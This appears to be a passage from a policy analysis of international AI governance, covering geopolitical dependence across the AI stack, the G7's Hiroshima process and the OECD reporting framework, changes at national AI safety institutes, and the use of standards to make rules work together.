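| Minerals, energy and water | China dominates the processing of critical minerals; energy and water vary by region | Allied suppliers, stockpiles, recycling, better grids |
| Chips | American design, Taiwanese manufacturing, South Korean memory, Dutch and Japanese equipment | Factories spread among allies, reserve stocks |
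| Cloud services and networks | Large American cloud companies; Chinese platforms at home | Several providers, systems that work together |
| Software and data | American and Chinese software; large data resources in both countries and India | Open standards, well-kept national datasets |
| Models | The United States and China at the frontier | Adapting open models, independent testing |
| Applications | Many countries | Local adaptation, contracts that allow a change of supplier |

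Skilled people and regulation affect every layer. The authors recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government accepts that it will rely on others and tries to set the terms of that reliance. For each layer, it should ask whether a disruption would delay everything else, whether it could improve its position within about three to five years, and whether other suppliers exist. If they don't, it should ask how else it could limit the risk.

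The report advises the United States to offer AI in parts that customers can adapt, with training and other support, rather than as a complete American package. It advises the European Union to concentrate its computing centres where conditions are best and use foreign technology where it makes sense. Most other countries are advised to start with local applications on partly foreign infrastructure, as India has done. Later they could pool their strengths in a third stack, with the aircraft manufacturer Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents. The report assesses China's strengths and weaknesses but offers it no comparable advice. It is therefore more useful to countries coping with the rivalry than to anyone trying to reduce it.

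The report's ranking of countries is rough. It gives points for top-five places in various datasets, and it lists computing hardware as the one layer in which EU members do not lead, although the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that make the most advanced chips. The main finding doesn't depend on the ranking, though. China has restricted exports of rare earths and the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips, and both measures did harm because the other side had few alternatives. Rivals that depend on each other have a reason to talk, but they can also use that dependence to coerce each other. A country that has been cut off has good reason to build its own supply, which then leaves it with less reason to cooperate.

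Both powers are also forming their own groups. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025 and presents it as a platform for countries to innovate together. By August 2026, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Its nonbinding declaration had 24 signatories by August 2026, including the European Union, according to Tanner and colleagues.

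Participants at the July dialogue doubted the substance of both the Chinese organisation and Pax Silica. Speakers noted that the Chinese organisation had no Western members and few African ones, and it was described as "more of an optics exercise". Several people asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan. At least 140 UN members had not signed up to either.

Metcalfe's law gives a rough idea of the damage a real split would do. If twenty institutions divide into two groups of ten with no contact between them, the possible links fall from 190 to 90, even though every institution is still open. Extra links within each group would not make up for this, because the lost links are between the two countries with about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. This makes the UN more important to a network than its capacity-building work alone would suggest.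 The United States and China supported each other's General Assembly resolutions on AI in 2024, and the United States still sent a White House adviser to Geneva in 2026. But participants at the July dialogue expected little of substance from the General Assembly that September unless the two countries first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving AI models that anyone can download.

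## What should the G7, the OECD and the AI safety institutes do?

Wyckoff and his co-authors want the G7 to start new work on AI and the OECD to develop it, while other bodies test models, write standards and involve the rest of the world. They have not published this as a plan, so the table is a reconstruction from his GPAI essay and the joint papers. The rows on safety institutes and standards bodies are based only on the joint papers.

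| Body | Task | Advantage | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Start initiatives and give them political backing | Few members with similar interests and legal authority over many leading developers | No permanent staff, a new presidency every year, few countries |
| OECD | Work out the details, gather evidence, run the reporting | Permanent staff, steady income, networks of experts | Mostly rich members; its AI texts bind nobody |
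| UN | Convene all countries and widen access to AI | Nearly universal membership | Needs agreement between rivals |
| AI safety institutes | Test advanced models and agree on how to test them | Technical staff, and sometimes access before release | Depend on developers' consent and their own governments' priorities |
| Standards bodies | Turn principles and laws into procedures that companies can follow | Wide membership; one standard can serve several legal systems | Hard for small organisations and civil society to take part in |

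The roles overlap in practice. The International Telecommunication Union, for instance, is a UN agency that also writes technical standards.

### The G7 as a starting point

Kerry and colleagues call the G7 an "incubator" and rely mainly on two cases. The first is the OECD AI Principles, which began with Japan's proposal at the 2016 G7 ministers' meeting in Takamatsu and then moved to the OECD and the G20.

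The second began in May 2023, when Japan again held the presidency and the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in response to ChatGPT and similar systems. By the end of that year, the G7 had adopted guiding principles for everyone involved with advanced AI and a voluntary code of conduct for its developers. The code asks for 11 actions, including reducing risks, reporting publicly, helping people recognise AI-generated content and developing technical standards. By January 2026, a Friends Group of governments that support the process had grown to 57 countries and one region, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

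In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD for ways to "monitor the voluntary application" of the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD developed a questionnaire, tried it out that summer and launched it as the Hiroshima reporting framework at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The original version had 39 questions in seven sections, on identifying risks; managing risks and securing information; transparency; internal governance and incidents; marking AI-generated content; safety research; and benefits to society. The OECD publishes the answers.

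Both cases show that a text can spread from the G7 to a much larger group, but they are weaker evidence that the work starts there. Kerry and colleagues themselves say that IEEE, an engineers' association that writes standards, produced broad ethical principles for AI before the G7 took up the subject. The Hiroshima code was based on promises that leading developers had already made to the White House. The G7 added the backing of seven governments and a request to an organisation with staff. This was valuable, but it helped spread the ideas more than it created them. By 2023 researchers had counted 200 sets of AI principles and guidelines, many of them similar, so principles like the OECD's would probably have spread without the Takamatsu meeting.

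Japan may explain as much of the success as the G7 does. It held the presidency at the start of both cases and has stayed involved since. The Friends Group adopted its latest action plan in Tokyo in March 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Nine of the first 24 organisations to answer the questionnaire were Japanese. GPAI also began with two G7 presidencies, Canada's and France's, but did much worse. A G7 initiative seems to need a sponsor that keeps working on it after its presidency ends and is willing to let other countries share in running it.

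### What the first reports contained

Bogen and colleagues wrote the fullest outside study of the reporting framework. Most of them worked at Brookings or the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. They include Kerry and Meltzer, who wrote the network paper with Wyckoff, but not Wyckoff himself. Meltzer had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out, and Amazon is one of the companies that filed a report. Because the group is sympathetic to the framework, its criticisms are more persuasive than its praise.

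They read all 24 reports filed by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some people who had designed or used the framework. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation, so the survey cannot show how widely known the framework is. Even in this interested group, about half knew of the framework but not in detail.

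The benefits they describe are mostly internal. Filling in the questionnaire can make a company decide who is responsible for what, collect scattered policies in one place and notice gaps. Business customers can also use the published report to judge a supplier. These benefits are plausible, particularly for companies with immature procedures. But the evidence for them is what participants and observers say, and the study does not measure whether any company's systems became safer.

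Bogen and colleagues found the reports hard to compare. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Some wrote as developers and others as deployers, which use somebody else's model. About a third relied heavily on links to outside pages, which a company can change after filing. The flexibility that allowed these differences also let very different organisations take part, from makers of frontier models to firms with fewer than ten employees.

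Verification was a bigger problem. Many questions took the form "Does your organisation do X?", and companies could answer by saying they had a policy. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. Some developers of the largest models, which had the staff to answer fully, gave less detail than smaller firms and pointed to documents they had already published.

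The OECD does not fill this gap. According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether its answers are true. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information or acting against its own report, but someone else would have to discover this first. The G7 had asked for monitoring, but the framework is closer to a public collection of organisations' own reports.

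### Version 2.0 and the Évian summit

Version 2.0, which the OECD (2026) launched on 28 May after a pilot in seven countries, addresses several of these complaints. It distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. It covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and is simpler for small firms. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written explanations. As the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* points out, this lets readers count how many organisations report a practice and see how they carry it out. The change should make reports much easier to compare, but it doesn't help with verification, because a ticked box is no easier to check than a written explanation.

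More than 50 organisations pledged at the launch to report under the new version. By late November 2026, the OECD's public list had 35 new reports, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but only about 20 came from organisations that had pledged. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank had pledged but not yet filed. About two-thirds of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had done so again. These figures may improve, since the OECD accepts reports at any time and its next analysis will use those received by 15 January 2027, a deadline extended from 1 September.

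A G7 presidency may also encourage organisations in the host country to report. No French organisation reported in 2025. In 2026, when France held the presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0, French organisations submitted ten of the 35 reports.

But when the G7 leaders met at Évian, in France, about three weeks after the launch, their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, as Tanner and colleagues observed. In their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, and asked the G7's cyber experts to share more information about frontier models. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The G7 Research Group thought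 digital commitments at Évian were a smaller share of the total than in 2025 but had more substance.

The OECD kept collecting reports even though the G7 leaders did not mention them. This is somewhat encouraging for Wyckoff and his co-authors, because a network is supposed to keep working when one part loses interest. But the G7 mainly contributed political backing, and companies have less reason to spend staff time on a voluntary report if heads of government no longer ask about it. The leaders' new concerns, such as cyberattacks and access to models, also require more than a description of company policy.

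### What has become of the AI safety institutes?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops testing methods. The idea spread quickly after the UK's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. By the time of the network paper, the UK, the United States, South Korea, Canada and France had founded or announced institutes, while Singapore and the EU's AI Office did similar work. In November 2024 they formed an international network.

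Kerry and colleagues expected these institutes to produce guidance on testing, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They also wanted the institutes to develop common approaches to assessing risk and to recognize each other's test results. If Japan's institute accepted a British result, a developer would not have to repeat the test there. The institutes could also share incident reports to build up evidence that no single country had.

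The institutes' names, and to some extent their work, have since changed. Britain now has an AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the institutes' network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

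The network's new name is clumsy but accurate. Its members had just completed their first guidance on best practice when they met in Seoul in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance, which explains how outside evaluators should define what they are testing, choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper records. It also covers the settings under which a model runs and the criteria for scoring its answers. Two institutes that differ on such points can test the same model and get different results, so they need common guidance before they can recognise each other's findings. The guidance does not commit any government to accept those findings. The network's next task is to write guidance on testing agents.

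The American institute, CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, has gained access to developers while losing some of its independence and openness. In August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which it later renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so five of the world's most important developers have agreed to let it examine their models. The new agreements provide for evaluations before release, with a focus on national security, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

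The executive order of June 2026 created the voluntary scheme for access to models up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues note that it gives the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, and reduces NIST to a consultative role. A classified process decides which models the scheme covers. The order does not directly mention testing, and it is unclear how the scheme will connect with CAISI's own evaluations.

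Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House completed the framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, its metrics or its starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret in September. CAISI had appointed a director in the spring, but by November it had no permanent leader. It had also stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

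This is a serious problem for the network that Wyckoff and his co-authors described. Governments often have good reasons to keep details of a dangerous capability secret, and Canada's institute has argued for withholding some of them while being open about an evaluation's purpose and method. But other institutes cannot recognise a test unless they know how the tester ran it. Britain and the remaining members can continue to improve the methods, but they cannot easily replace the United States, whose government has authority over most of the leading developers.

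At the Forum for Cooperation on AI's July 2026 dialogue, participants generally agreed that independent evaluation needs to extend beyond government institutes. Several wanted evaluation to continue after release, because models change. Outside evaluators would make the system less dependent on one government, though they too would need developers to give them access.

### Standards, anchors and hooks

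A company that accepts the principle that its AI should be "robust" still has to decide which tests to run, who signs off on the results and what records to keep. Technical standards specify these details, and a company can follow the same standard in countries with quite different laws. Shared standards are the main way Kerry and colleagues hope to achieve interoperability, meaning that countries' rules and standards work together without being identical.

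AI standards are plentiful. In January 2025 a British database listed some 254 that were finished or under development. The largest group came from a joint committee, with members from 59 countries, of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. The EU's AI Act also relies on standards. Companies can use them to show that they meet its requirements, and European bodies are writing some for this purpose.

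Participants at the forum's April 2026 dialogue described the sequence as public debate, principles, regulation, standards and finally assurance, in which someone checks that a company has done what it should. They also said that small organisations and civil society find it hard to take part in ISO's work, and that European standards may become the world's default although outsiders have little influence over them. One participant added that technical systems should aim for interoperability, but that laws need only be compatible. The distinction is useful because governments can mistake a policy choice for a technical necessity.

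The same dialogue discussed *Decoding AI Governance*, a separate draft report that tries to map how all these texts connect. As Tanner and colleagues describe it, the report sorts the texts by subject, such as safety or accountability, and into layers from the abstract to the practical. It counts eight layers in 2020 and 15 in 2025. It also identifies "anchors", which other texts build on, and "hooks", which attach to an anchor in another layer or subject. A text can be both. For example, the Hiroshima reporting framework is an anchor for more detailed texts on identifying and managing risk, and a hook when someone connects it to the transparency obligations in the EU AI Act.

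A company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe has to document its risks for the AI Act, and may have signed the accompanying code of practice. It can reuse that evidence to answer the Hiroshima questionnaire, and a customer in Japan can then read the result in a common format. In June 2026 the French AI safety centre CeSIA compared the two sets of requirements. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, it found that 80 per cent of the questions in version 2.0 of the questionnaire concern matters that the EU rules also cover, and that 58 per cent of these align strongly or partly. That is about 46 per cent of all the questions, so the overlap would save a company some work, but less than the 80 per cent figure suggests.

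The connection also works mainly in one direction. Preparing for the EU's rules makes a Hiroshima report easier to write, but the OECD warns that filing one does not count as compliance with any other framework, so a company that files must still meet all its EU obligations. For the connection to matter more, regulators would have to accept parts of a Hiroshima report as evidence of compliance, which they could hardly do while nobody checks the contents.

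Maps of this kind can reduce duplicated paperwork and show where rules really conflict, but they cannot resolve those conflicts. Participants in April also warned of "anchor inflation", in which so many texts count as foundations that the label stops being useful. They thought the OECD AI Principles and the OECD's definition of AI came closest to being universal anchors.

### Does voluntary reporting change anything?

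A sceptic can say that the Hiroshima process and the OECD's reporting framework have only produced descriptions of what companies were doing anyway. Developers choose whether to report and what to include. Neither Meta nor xAI appears on the OECD's list. Chinese developers are not eligible, and Bogen and colleagues found that the same is true of organisations from 13 countries whose governments belong to the Friends Group, including Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. By the time of their study, fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped to design the framework had filed a report, which makes it hard to blame others for not taking part.

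A voluntary report is a first step that others can make more demanding. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers take good reports into account when they buy AI, choose partners or award funding. They also want companies to say which parts of a report an outsider has audited, and what they have changed since the last one. Legislators can go further and require disclosure, as California did with SB 53. A questionnaire that companies already know how to answer would make these steps easier.

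This reply is reasonable but, for now, mostly a forecast. The reports have made some company practices easier to see and may have tidied up a few internal procedures. Nobody has yet shown that a developer tested a model more thoroughly, or delayed its release, because of a report. Some companies may also resist changes that would make the reports more useful. University of Tokyo researchers met with objections when they interviewed 11 of the participating organisations and proposed scoring or ranking the reports.
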